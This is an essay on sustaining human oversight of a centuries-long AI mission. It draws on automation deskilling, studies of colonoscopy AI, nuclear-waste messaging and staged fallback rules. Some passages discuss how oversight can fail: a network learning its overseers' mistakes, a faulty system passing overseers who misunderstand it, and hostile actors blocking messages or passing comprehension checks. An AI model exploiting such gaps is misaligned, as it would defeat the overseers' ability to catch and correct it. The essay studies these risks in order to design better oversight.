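In the pump example, the correct interval stayed at 40 days while the overseers' belief moved to 91, leaving a gap of 51 days. If the network had also been replacing the pump's bearings with parts it made itself, and these needed inspection every 20 days, the gap would have grown to 71 days. If the new parts had needed inspection every 90 days instead, the gap would have shrunk to one day by luck, although the overseers would still have had no good reason for their belief.

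System drift also weakens the remedies for drift in understanding. Suppose 3 per cent of the facts about the network stop being true during each term. After 37 terms, only 32 per cent of a perfectly preserved manual from year 0 would still be true. If overseers kept 95 per cent of their knowledge at each handover and relearned nothing, their accurate knowledge would fall to about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for an unchanging system.

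In this example, which uses invented rates, if overseers recovered 10 per cent of the missing knowledge each term by studying the current system, their understanding would level off at about 59 per cent. Those who relied on the old manual would also learn facts that were no longer true, and might be more confident because they had checked. The old records are still useful for finding out when and why the system changed.

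The people and the system may also influence each other. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that chains of learning between neural networks can lead to "model collapse", in which models gradually lose information about the original data. A network that trained on its own old reports could drift in this way. If it also trained on its overseers' corrections, it would learn their mistakes too. Overseers who mistakenly believed that inspections were due every 91 days might "correct" the network each time it requested an earlier one, until it stopped making those requests. The network's schedule would then match the overseers' belief, and they might not discover the error until a pump failed.

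## Does relying on the machine weaken the people who must check it?

When a pump fails after the network has run the pumps for a century, the overseers may have to find the fault and take over, though none of them has ever run a pump. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation puts people in this position, writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

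A designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens. But the routine work was also their practice, so they now face harder problems with less preparation.

Bainbridge describes operators changing a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator does this smoothly in a few steps, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only monitored the plant for years may perform like a beginner. If the output swings, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or her correction was clumsy. She also takes over only when something has probably already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

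Relying on the machine also weakens operators' ability to diagnose problems. People more easily recall knowledge they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called in during an emergency has no time to do this.

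Watching the machine is hard too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the network ran a leaking pump faster to keep the flow constant, overseers would see a normal flow until the pump reached its top speed.

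Engineers often install a computer because it makes better decisions than people, and then ask a person to judge whether its decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which access to the AI model GPT-4, now an old model, barely helped doctors diagnose written cases. They scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. In other studies that Sánchez reviews, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and training in how AI works didn't stop wrong advice from misleading them.

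Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. Suppose the network needs human help with a serious fault in 4 per cent of years. About 72 per cent of overseers would finish an 8-year term without ever handling one. If engineers cut the rate to 1 per cent, about 92 per cent would. The network would be safer, but its overseers would have less experience of the faults that remained.

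### Overseers who never did the work themselves

In Bainbridge's time, former manual operators monitored many automated plants. She reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have.

An oversight office would reach those later generations early in its mission. Suppose overseers on a 300-year mission classify the network's sensor readings by hand for the first 10 years and then let the network do it. If careers last 30 years, the last person who did the work by hand retires around year 40, and the last person taught by someone who did it retires around year 70. For the remaining 230 years, nobody in the office has done the work or learned it from someone who had.

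An overseer whose skill has faded remembers what good work looked like and may notice that she can no longer do it. Someone who never had the skill can't make that comparison, so she may not know that anything is missing.

People sometimes resist giving up practice. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual control. Operators of a seabed network might be able to run a few stations by hand. Nobody could do that with a probe at Alpha Centauri, so its overseers would have to practise on simulators. Bainbridge points out that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody knows about.

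### Two studies of doctors who used AI

Some of the most direct evidence about fading skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can now mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

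Without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the first period and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

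A heavier workload could also explain the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who wasn't an author of the study, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors would probably find fewer adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

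Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after AI was removed. Before the study, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

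| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better while they had AI. As a group, they also had a higher rate after losing it than before using it, but the difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor had done each examination. The researchers had expected the doctors to learn something lasting from the AI, but found no clear sign of that either.

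The two studies' findings are closer than their headlines make them seem. An odds ratio compares the odds of finding a growth after using AI with the odds before, so 1 means no change. The Polish estimate is 0.69 (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.89), and the estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors is 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss would fit both, although the studies used different AI tools and measured different things.

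The Norwegian trial deserves at least as much weight, because its researchers planned it in advance and followed doctors after taking the AI away. But three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. No group worked without AI throughout, so growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill, though Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a later review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

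Even if AI did cause the Polish doctors' results to fall, they may have lost attention rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, citing a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected AI support. This could help explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. The Polish doctors knew the AI would be back within days, while the Norwegians had to manage without it for the whole last phase. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it matters for an oversight office because inattention might end as soon as people knew they were on their own, whereas a lost skill would take time to rebuild.

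The Polish figures also show how easily an office could miss a decline. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when they used it and 22.4 per cent when they did not, so it seemed to help. But both rates were below the earlier rate of 28.4 per cent, although the drop for examinations with AI could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors working without it were already doing worse than usual.

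### Learning with the machine's help

The doctors in both studies had learned to do colonoscopies before they used AI in the study. Later overseers would be more like people who learn a task with AI from the start, and there is some evidence on this from programming. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) cites an experiment in which people used AI while learning a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. They later understood its concepts less well and were worse at finding errors, and the AI hadn't saved them a significant amount of time. Heidari and Mohseni give no figures for the size of these effects.

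Finding errors is close to what an overseer does. A recruit who used the network's explanations to get through every exercise could finish training on schedule and still be unable to tell when an explanation was wrong. The effect probably depends on how people use the AI. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain real understanding with its help, but recommend that new researchers do the skill-building parts of their work without it until they are competent.

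People may not notice how AI affects their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own large projects were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The trial measured speed, not skill, and the tools are now out of date. Still, it is a reason to doubt an overseer who feels sure she could manage without the network.

### Saving money now and losing understanding later

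*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that organisations can lose understanding through ordinary staffing decisions, a process it calls "borrowing against future human understanding". Because an AI system's output looks like the work of skilled people, managers conclude that the system has replaced that skill. They hire fewer juniors, who would have learned by working beside experienced colleagues. The output continues, but fewer people can diagnose a new kind of failure or train a successor.

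Suppose an office has 12 experienced overseers, one retires each year, and the managers stop hiring because the network needs little help. They save money from the first year, and the reports arrive as usual. When they decide after ten years to rebuild the office, only two overseers are left to teach the recruits.

Rohde's comparison with debt may be too hopeful. A borrower who falls behind can often repay the money with interest, but an office can't recover tacit knowledge after the last person who had it has died.

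Rohde presents no new data and generalises mainly from software to other kinds of work. He also accepts that AI can support people well in bounded and well-governed settings. Organisations show some sign of recognising the problem. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, banking and aviation. They drew from the interviews eight dimensions for assessing how an organisation establishes trust in AI-assisted software work. One is whether the organisation can sustain its workforce's capability, though the list doesn't measure how much capability anyone has lost.

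### Has science always lost understanding without harm?

Heidari and Mohseni consider an objection to their own view, that people have always stopped understanding things their predecessors understood. They give the example of physicists, few of whom can derive the results their instruments rely on. Similarly, few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Science has continued to progress anyway, so perhaps overseers could also do without some of the understanding their predecessors had.

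Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to somebody else. A biologist who doesn't know how a statistical test works can ask a statistician, who can explain it and answer for mistakes. AI can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it. Earlier tools automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, but AI can do the whole job, including the checking that would otherwise expose its errors.

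They illustrate the difference with mathematics. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can verify. A mathematician could confirm that such a proof is correct without learning why the result is true, and perhaps nobody would know why.

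This reply needs the word "usually" because, long before AI existed, people sometimes died without passing on their understanding, as the last khipu readers did. Such cases don't support the objection, because the loss left most khipus only partly readable. The objection also relies mostly on losses that science survived, which are easier to find than losses that ended a line of work.

Medicine gives the objection better support. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and that the same is still true of lithium. Doctors could do this fairly safely because they could see how their patients responded. Overseers could likewise rely on a part of the network they don't understand if they could check its results quickly and independently. Such checks aren't possible for a waste store whose first leak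 might come in 200 years, or for a probe that chooses what to report.

An office could use the reply to decide what knowledge it most needs to protect. Before handing a task to the network, it could ask who else would still understand that task. If overseers stopped predicting tides by hand, they could hire somebody from a university that taught the method. But perhaps only this office can tell from station 14's readings whether a sensor is failing, and if its staff lost that skill, they would have nobody to ask.

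Heidari and Mohseni argue philosophically and don't measure how much understanding AI has displaced. Part of their argument rests on the view that understanding is valuable in itself, which an oversight office needn't accept. The office needs only their practical reason, which is that until people can confirm an AI system's reliability and aims without depending on AI, they need some check that doesn't rely wholly on the system. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would be weaker if people could verify that the system's aims were right.

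### What short studies can tell us about later generations

Nobody has measured how quickly an institution loses the ability to challenge a machine it relies on. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate this with a simulation. In the model, institutions lose capacity each year as they delegate decisions to AGI, and lose more when they don't use the capacity they still have. In all three main scenarios, the institutions pass a point of no return within decades.

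The yearly rates behind this result are unreliable. The paper supports its figure for the loss of unused skills by citing *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, an odd source for a claim about skill decay. It also converts monthly losses of 10 to 20 per cent into 8 to 12 per cent a year in one place and 60 to 95 per cent a year in another. The first conversion is far too low, because a monthly loss of 10 per cent compounds to about 72 per cent in a year.

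The conclusion would be unreliable even with better estimates of the rates, because the paper's equation for capacity has no term for relearning. Capacity can fall or stay the same but never rise, so any steady loss must eventually take it below whatever threshold the modeller chooses. In the earlier model of handovers, by contrast, knowledge levelled off once successors could recover some of what was missing.

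The colonoscopy studies can't supply the missing rate. In Poland, detection without AI fell by about a fifth between the two periods, but two measurements can't show whether a decline will continue, level off or reverse. Short studies can show whether people's unaided performance changes soon after they start using AI and, if researchers then take the AI away, whether it recovers.

The colonoscopy studies also tested doctors who already had experience. Most of the Polish doctors had trained long before the AI was introduced, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done 100 colonoscopies. The results therefore don't show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the first day, from a teacher who did the same. The programming experiment comes closer, but it covers only one generation of learners. To study the effect directly, researchers would have to compare successive groups of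 trainees over several decades.

Institutions could also respond over that time. Hospitals count how often doctors find adenomas, so they can notice a decline and change their training. An oversight office would have to create a similar measure and start using it before the network took over the work. If it began measuring in year 60, it would treat the skill of year 60 as normal, just as a trainee who joined one of the Polish centres in early 2022 might have thought 22.4 per cent was the usual rate.

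## How can understanding be handed on and checked for centuries?

Planners of nuclear waste repositories have been trying since at least the early 1980s to pass knowledge to distant generations, because some of the waste will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Their task is easier in one respect than overseeing an AI system, because later generations mainly need to know to leave the waste alone. Builders of deep repositories rely on rock, clay and metal to contain it, so it should stay safe even if everybody forgets about it, provided nobody drills into it. The overseers of a probe or a seabed network would need to know much more, so a method that works for waste might be inadequate for them.

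### A relay of warnings and an "atomic priesthood"

In September 1981, the US Human Interference Task Force submitted a report on how to keep people from disturbing buried waste for 10,000 years. The task force concluded in a 1984 study that long-term communication was the main way to do this, according to *Passive Institutional Controls* by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates some US repositories.

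Thomas Sebeok, one of the group's consultants, studied signs and how people interpret them. Sebeok (1982), in *Pandora's Box*, argued that no single message would stay reliable for 10,000 years. Modern readers easily misunderstand Middle English and can't understand Old English. Pictures can mislead people too, and he reproduced a drawing of a crowd that might be fighting or dancing. He recommended repeating each warning in words, pictures and symbols, so that a reader who misunderstood one form might understand another.

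He also proposed a relay, in which people today would write a warning for only the next three generations, in modern English with familiar pictures. They would put a second message beside it, with a request that readers rewrite the warning in about 250 years in whatever form worked best then, and pass on the same request. Archives would hold similar instructions, so later experts could update the scientific details as well as the language.

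Sebeok's numbers are not quite consistent. He counted 300 generations in 10,000 years, so three generations last about a century. For the next 150 years, people would depend on a warning that nobody had written for them. He later described a faster relay, telling the Los Angeles Times (1991) that each generation should renew the warning.

Even at 250-year intervals, the relay needs about 40 renewals. If one missed renewal broke the relay, each renewal would need a 98.3 per cent chance of success to give the relay an even chance of lasting. In practice, people could renew the text late if they could still read the old version. But Sebeok admitted that nobody could be sure later generations would obey the request.

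He suggested an "atomic priesthood" to make them more likely to obey. Its members would be physicists, linguists, anthropologists and other experts, independent of the government, who would choose their own successors. Only they would know the full truth about the waste. Everyone else would learn a legend and take part in a yearly ritual, so that superstition kept them away from the site. The folklore specialists he consulted knew of no precedent except the curses on Egyptian tombs, which hadn't stopped robbers.

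The term came from the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, and Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025) reports that nobody adopted the idea. Musch (2016), in *The Atomic Priesthood and Nuclear Waste Management*, argues that the plan is undemocratic because a small group would deceive everybody else. The founders also couldn't control how the priesthood developed, and it could split into rival sects or use its secrets to gain political power. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, a priesthood of this kind helps its founders dominate other planets and later forgets the science behind its rituals. In Walter Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, monks spend centuries copying technical documents that they no longer understand. Both examples are fictional, but the khipus of Tupicocha show that people can preserve records they no longer understand.

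Musch also gives the best argument for the idea, which is that religious institutions have often outlived states and even civilisations. Sebeok played down the religious part, telling the Los Angeles Times that the priesthood was "merely a fancy term for a self-perpetuating committee or task force". An oversight office could sensibly train its own successors, as such a committee would. But secrecy would be especially harmful for it, because overseers have to know when to use a switch, and a superstition might only keep people away from it. If outsiders knew only a legend, they could not notice if the overseers had misunderstood the machine.

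### Warnings that might attract people

A later US project abandoned the deception. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes how two teams of experts designed warnings for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository about 655 metres down in a salt bed in New Mexico. The 13 experts included linguists, anthropologists, astronomers and an artist. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the US research centre that ran the project, their principles included making messages truthful and building with materials that nobody would want to steal and recycle.

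The messages come in four levels. The first is that people made something here, and the second is that it is dangerous. The third explains what lies below, who put it there, when and why. The fourth is a set of detailed records with maps, tables and diagrams. A reader who can't follow the diagrams may still understand the first two levels, perhaps from the shape of the site alone, which in one design was ground covered with huge stone spikes.

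A field of giant spikes could also make people curious. Musch raises the possibility that warnings would attract tomb raiders, and the Sandia teams considered archaeologists and scientists among the people who might dig. A later society might also understand the danger and still want the copper in some waste containers, though the project assumed that anyone who knew what was there, and how dangerous it was, would leave it alone. Removing the markers would stop them from attracting people, but somebody drilling for water would then have no warning.

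Nobody can test these designs over the period that matters. In an earlier part of the project, four teams imagined what societies might exist near the site during the next 10,000 years. *Expert judgement on inadvertent human intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* explains that the project relied on expert judgement because no experiment, observation or model could settle the question. The US Department of Energy later asked the EPA to assume that markers and records would make intrusion 99 per cent less likely for the first 700 years. The EPA refused in 1998 because the department hadn't used a formal process of expert judgement to derive the figure. Trauth and colleagues note that the EPA's rules never allow planners to assume that markers will eliminate the chance of accidental intrusion.

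### Two routes to a later reader

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, ran a programme on preserving "records, knowledge and memory" from 2011 to 2018. Planners in the 1980s had mainly wanted to keep people out of nuclear waste sites. The aim now is to preserve information that later generations can use (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020), which is closer to the problem an oversight office faces.

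The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Developing a Key Information File for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (2019) recommends sending information by two routes at once. On the first, each generation reviews the information, makes sure people can still read and understand it, and passes it on. Archives, regulators and schools can help. On the second, the information goes directly from its writer to a reader far in the future, for example on a stone marker or in a sealed time capsule.

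The two routes tend to fail for different reasons. A war might close the archive but leave the stone standing. A change of language might make the stone unreadable, but archivists who had kept translating their files could still read them. The second route is much less useful for a machine that learns, because nobody can update a sealed capsule. A reader in year 200 could learn from a capsule sealed in year 0 who built the network and why, but probably not how it now works.

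A repository may produce more than 10,000 records, far too many for most readers. The agency therefore proposes a key information file of about 40 pages for educated non-specialists. It covers where the site is, what it contains, how the danger falls over time, what would happen if somebody disturbed it, and where to find more detailed records. Schools, libraries and local offices would hold copies. Each file would also list other repositories around the world, so that people could learn of a site even if every local record were lost. Three draft files existed by 2019, for sites in the United States, Sweden and France.

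Specialists would use a larger set of essential records. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Compiling a Set of Essential Records for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (2019), at least two copies would exist, one at the repository and one in a national archive. The agency bases the set on what present specialists would need to make their own safety assessment, find out why earlier people made their decisions, and retrieve material from the site. It doesn't try to guess what a distant society will want to know.

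The first two of these would suit an oversight office well. If overseers have the measurements, assumptions and methods behind an old conclusion that the network is safe, they can work out the answer again and perhaps find a mistake, rather than having to trust its authors. The records should also explain why the builders chose one design over another, which Voyager's engineers often left out.

The agency warns editors not to confuse what designers intended with what builders built. A learning system may also have changed since it was built. An overseer in year 200 could easily read "the network inspects each pump every 40 days" as a description of the present network when it was only the builders' plan. Each statement therefore needs a date and a label showing whether it describes a plan, the system as built or a recent observation. Old editions should stay in the archive so people can trace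 how the network changed.

The Nuclear Energy Agency expects people to supervise a repository directly for around 100 years, until they close it. For a few hundred years after that, regulators or the public would watch over it less closely. A 300-year AI mission would need close supervision for the whole period, about three times as long. The agency warns that records can disappear within a few years or decades, well before a repository closes.

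The programme has produced guidance, draft files and an example of how to choose records, but nobody knows whether a reader in 300 years would understand them. Planners could test a file now by asking people from another country or profession to use it. This would expose unexplained terms, though it couldn't reproduce three centuries of change.

### Practices that make people use what they know

If a file goes unread for a century, people may not discover that they can't understand it until they need it. Some institutions reduce this risk by making each generation use the knowledge it inherits.

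Builders have rebuilt the main buildings of Ise Shrine in Japan about every 20 years since the late seventh century. They follow the established design and build on a plot beside the old shrine, which stays standing while they work. A carpenter can help as a learner in his twenties, take charge of work in his forties and advise others in his sixties. The rebuilding completed in 2013 was the 62nd and cost about 57 billion yen. Civil wars interrupted the cycle for more than 120 years in the 15th and 16th centuries, so the carpenters who resumed it couldn't have learned from anyone who had done the full work. Some details may have changed as a result.

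Rebuilding the shrine preserves the skill of making it, including much that would be hard to write down. But the carpenters aim to reproduce a design, and they could do this well without knowing the original reasons for it. Overseers also need to ask whether their system's design is still right.

In many countries, operators of nuclear power plants must review the safety of each plant about every ten years. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency lists 14 subjects for such a review, including ageing equipment, possible hazards and how the staff work together. Engineers compare the plant with current standards as well as those its builders followed, and a regulator judges their case. A new cohort of engineers therefore has to argue again that the plant is safe. The review takes years of specialist work and can lead to expensive repairs. It can also become a formality if engineers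 copy the last report and change the dates. The United States relies instead on continuous inspection and the renewal of operating licences, so experts don't all agree that a review every ten years is necessary.

Repository planners do something similar while a site is under development. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, they usually write a new safety case, the full argument that the site will be safe, before each major licensing step. The last step is closure, after which people no longer have this regular reason to go through the argument again.

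US nuclear weapons scientists have had to judge machines they couldn't fully test. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in September 1992, after more than 1,000 of them, and many of the scientists who took part retired over the next three decades. The heads of the three weapons laboratories still had to assess every year whether the weapons were safe and reliable. Their staff took weapons apart to look for signs of ageing, tested components and compared computer simulations with data from past nuclear tests. US law also requires each laboratory to use "red teams", groups of experts who challenge its assessment.

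This preserves the ability to reason about a weapon without setting it off, but the wider programme costs billions of dollars a year. Some knowledge was still lost, and engineers in the 2000s had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material in one type of warhead. Scientists also used the old test data to improve their simulations, so a good match with those data is weaker evidence about an aged or altered weapon.

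| Practice | What it preserves | What it costs | What people could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding Ise Shrine | The skill of making the buildings | About 57 billion yen in the latest cycle | The reasons for the design |
| Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants | The argument that a plant is safe | Years of specialist work, and sometimes repairs | An assumption copied from the last review |
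| Weapons assessment without explosive tests | Judgement about a device nobody can fully test | Billions of dollars a year for the wider programme | An error that the simulations and their users share |

Weapons assessment is the closest of these to overseeing a probe, because overseers can't cause a real disaster to test their understanding. But a warhead, unlike a probe, doesn't learn. All three practices also depend on a sponsor that cares a great deal about the result, and a survey network might not have one.

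### How to check that overseers understand

An office can use comprehension checks to find out whether its training works. It should grade overseers' predictions against what happened rather than against a predecessor's answers, which may also be wrong.

The office should include a much higher share of faulty cases than occurs in ordinary work. If a fault occurs in 2 per cent of weeks, someone can forecast a 2 per cent chance every week without reading any reports and get a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent. If half the cases were faulty, no constant forecast would score well, and an overseer could do better only by telling the cases apart.

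A check also needs enough cases. Suppose a good overseer judges 90 per cent of the test cases correctly, and someone who has learned only a few rules of thumb judges 70 per cent correctly. If the test has 10 cases and a pass mark of 8, the good overseer passes 93 per cent of the time and the other person 38 per cent. With 40 cases and a pass mark of 33, the good overseer passes about 96 per cent of the time and the other person about 6 per cent. Both calculations assume the cases are independent.

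An overseer can make a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. For example, an overseer might correctly predict that a pump will slow down, and explain that the network is saving power. The examiner could ask what would happen if power were plentiful, and run that case on a test copy. If the pump still slowed, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

Overseers also need to check that old records are still understood. In year 60, they could choose 50 log entries, such as "station 14 moved to class C after review", write down what each meant, and seal the answers for their successors. In year 190, an overseer would interpret an entry using the archive and then open the answer. If she thought class C meant something else, the office would learn that its manuals had become misleading and would also have the correct meaning. Sealed answers can become unreadable too, so the people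 in year 60 would have to write them for readers who don't share their background.

Overseers of a distant probe can test their understanding of it by forecasting reports that are already on their way. Any report that will arrive from Alpha Centauri in the next four years has already left the probe, but nobody on Earth can have seen it, so the test is fair. The overseers could take such a test every month without waiting 8.7 years for each reply, though it would cover only what the probe selected to send.

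### An illustrative schedule for 300 years

The illustrative schedule below combines these practices for the seabed network. No experiment supports these particular intervals. The office has two teams of eight overseers. Each overseer spends two years as an apprentice to the person she will replace, then eight years in the post.

| How often | What the office does | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
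| Every year | Each overseer takes a 40-case comprehension check and runs a few stations by hand | Fading skill and mistaken beliefs |
| Every 5 years | Staff build and start one station, or a full replica, from the records | Missing instructions and hidden dependences |
| Every 8 years | Each post passes to a trained apprentice, and the teams stagger the dates | Knowledge that only one person holds |
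| Every 10 years | One team works out the safety argument again, and the other tries to refute it | Outdated assumptions and forgotten reasons |
| Every 20 years | Newcomers try to interpret sealed cases using only the archive | Records that need private memory |

The intervals have to fit the time people spend in the office. An overseer who stayed for ten years would have only an even chance of seeing an event that happened every 20 years, like the rebuilding at Ise. That interval works at Ise because the carpenters have longer careers. With a new station every five years, each overseer would normally take part twice, once mainly to learn and once to teach. She would also see one of the safety reviews held every ten years.

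At the start of that review, the team writing the argument shouldn't see the previous version, because a team that begins by editing the old document is more likely to keep its errors. The members would first write down why they think the network is safe, based on its current design, measurements and known hazards. Then they would read the old argument and account for every difference. If the old version required pump inspections every 40 days and the new one every 91, they would need to find out whether the pumps had changed or somebody had made a mistake.

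The second team is useful only if it makes different mistakes. If each team misses a dangerous fault 20 per cent of the time and their misses are unrelated, both miss it 4 per cent of the time. If a shared misconception causes half of each team's misses and the rest are unrelated, both miss it about 11 per cent of the time. The office should therefore recruit the teams from different professions, train them separately, and have each submit its conclusions before it sees the other's. When they disagree, managers shouldn't simply compromise between the two conclusions, because one team may have found something the other can't see.

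At any time, this office would have 16 overseers and an average of four apprentices, or about 6,000 person-years of work over the mission. Twenty people might still be too few to maintain the most difficult skills, so the office would also need links with universities and other offices. The office's managers would face pressure to cut the programme whenever the network had run well for a few decades. The Nuclear Energy Agency advises repository planners to prepare while funding is available, and the same advice would apply here. The builders could put money aside before launch, though later governments might spend it on something else.

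People could also complete the whole schedule without learning much. Overseers might memorise old test cases, or examiners might pass their friends. Outsiders should write some of the cases and publish the scores. If scores rose while people became worse at handling real faults, the office would know the test was failing.

### What the system should do when oversight fails

The builders must also decide what the system should do if its overseers disappear or no longer understand it. The office could send a signed message each year confirming that enough overseers had passed their check. Independent people would have to set and mark the check, because a faulty system could pass overseers who had misunderstood it.

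One failure shouldn't trigger a change. In a team of eight good overseers, each with a 96 per cent chance of passing the 40-case test, there is about a 29 per cent chance every year that at least one will fail. If the rule required five of the eight to fail, chance alone would almost never trigger it. A badly written test could still make them all fail, so the other team should check the test before anyone acts on the result.

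Silence is harder to interpret, because the office may have closed, a fishing boat may have cut the cable, or an attacker may be blocking the messages. A probe at Alpha Centauri would go on receiving apparently normal messages for 4.37 years after the office closed, because messages take that long to arrive.

Halting is the simplest default, and a later visitor could easily understand what the machine had done. But halting could flood a waste store that relies on pumps or send a braking probe past its target, as could a stop command from overseers. Anyone who could block the annual message could also shut the system down. If a failed check led straight to a halt, overseers would be under great pressure to give one another passing results.

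A system that continued as normal would avoid these dangers and could survive several decades without oversight. ISEE-3 shows that people can sometimes regain command of an abandoned spacecraft. But nobody would catch the system's mistakes in the meantime. If the overseers disappeared in year 200, a network that made one decision a day and was right 99.99 per cent of the time would probably make three or four mistakes in the remaining century, and one of them might ruin the mission. The system would also keep drifting, so people who returned might find that none of their records described it.

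The system could instead carry on with only a short list of essential tasks, such as running pumps and recording measurements. It would not start new projects, rewrite its own software or take steps that nobody could undo. This is probably the best default for the seabed network, but it has risks. If people wrote the list in year 0, a task that was optional then may be essential by year 200. A system that stopped learning could also become less competent as the sea changed. A probe about to brake may have no safe way to avoid an irreversible step, because failing to brake is irreversible too.

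For the network, the builders could set up the response in stages:

1. If one overseer fails, she retrains and takes a new test while her colleagues cover her work. The network changes nothing.
2. If five members of a team fail, the other team takes over their decisions, and the network postpones any step that nobody could undo.
3. If both teams fail, or no valid message arrives for two years, the network narrows its activity to the essential list and saves a full copy of itself.
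4. If the silence lasts ten years, the network starts sending a short description of itself, in several languages and with pictures, to anyone who might be listening. It also explains how to find the archive.

The two-year and ten-year limits are arbitrary, and a probe would need longer ones because of the delay. Each overseer should rehearse the stages, since a default that nobody has practised could surprise the people it is meant to protect. Staff should also check the essential list at every ten-yearly safety review, so that the network never has to rely on a list two centuries old.

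People who came back after a long gap could take a comprehension check before the network resumed full activity. But passing would show only that they understood the network, and a hostile group might study hard enough to pass, so the people returning would also need some proof of their authority. Rightful successors, on the other hand, might have lost too much knowledge to pass. The network should therefore let them read its records and practise on a copy before they pass, while keeping its main controls closed.

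The builders can make all these choices less dangerous by giving the system a state in which it is safe without help. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes repositories as safe without people present. A waste store that drained by gravity could survive a halt that would flood one that relied on pumps. The builders would have to choose gravity drainage before construction, and it might cost more or limit where they could put the store.

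## Can AI explain the system to later generations?

An AI interpreter might help people who came back to a neglected network understand its records. It could read two centuries of logs in a few days, trace how their vocabulary had changed, and explain an entry such as "station 14 moved to class C after review" in the everyday language of year 200. It could also examine the running network and describe what the network had learned since the last manual. If each generation built its own interpreter, understanding the system would depend much less on 37 careful handovers.

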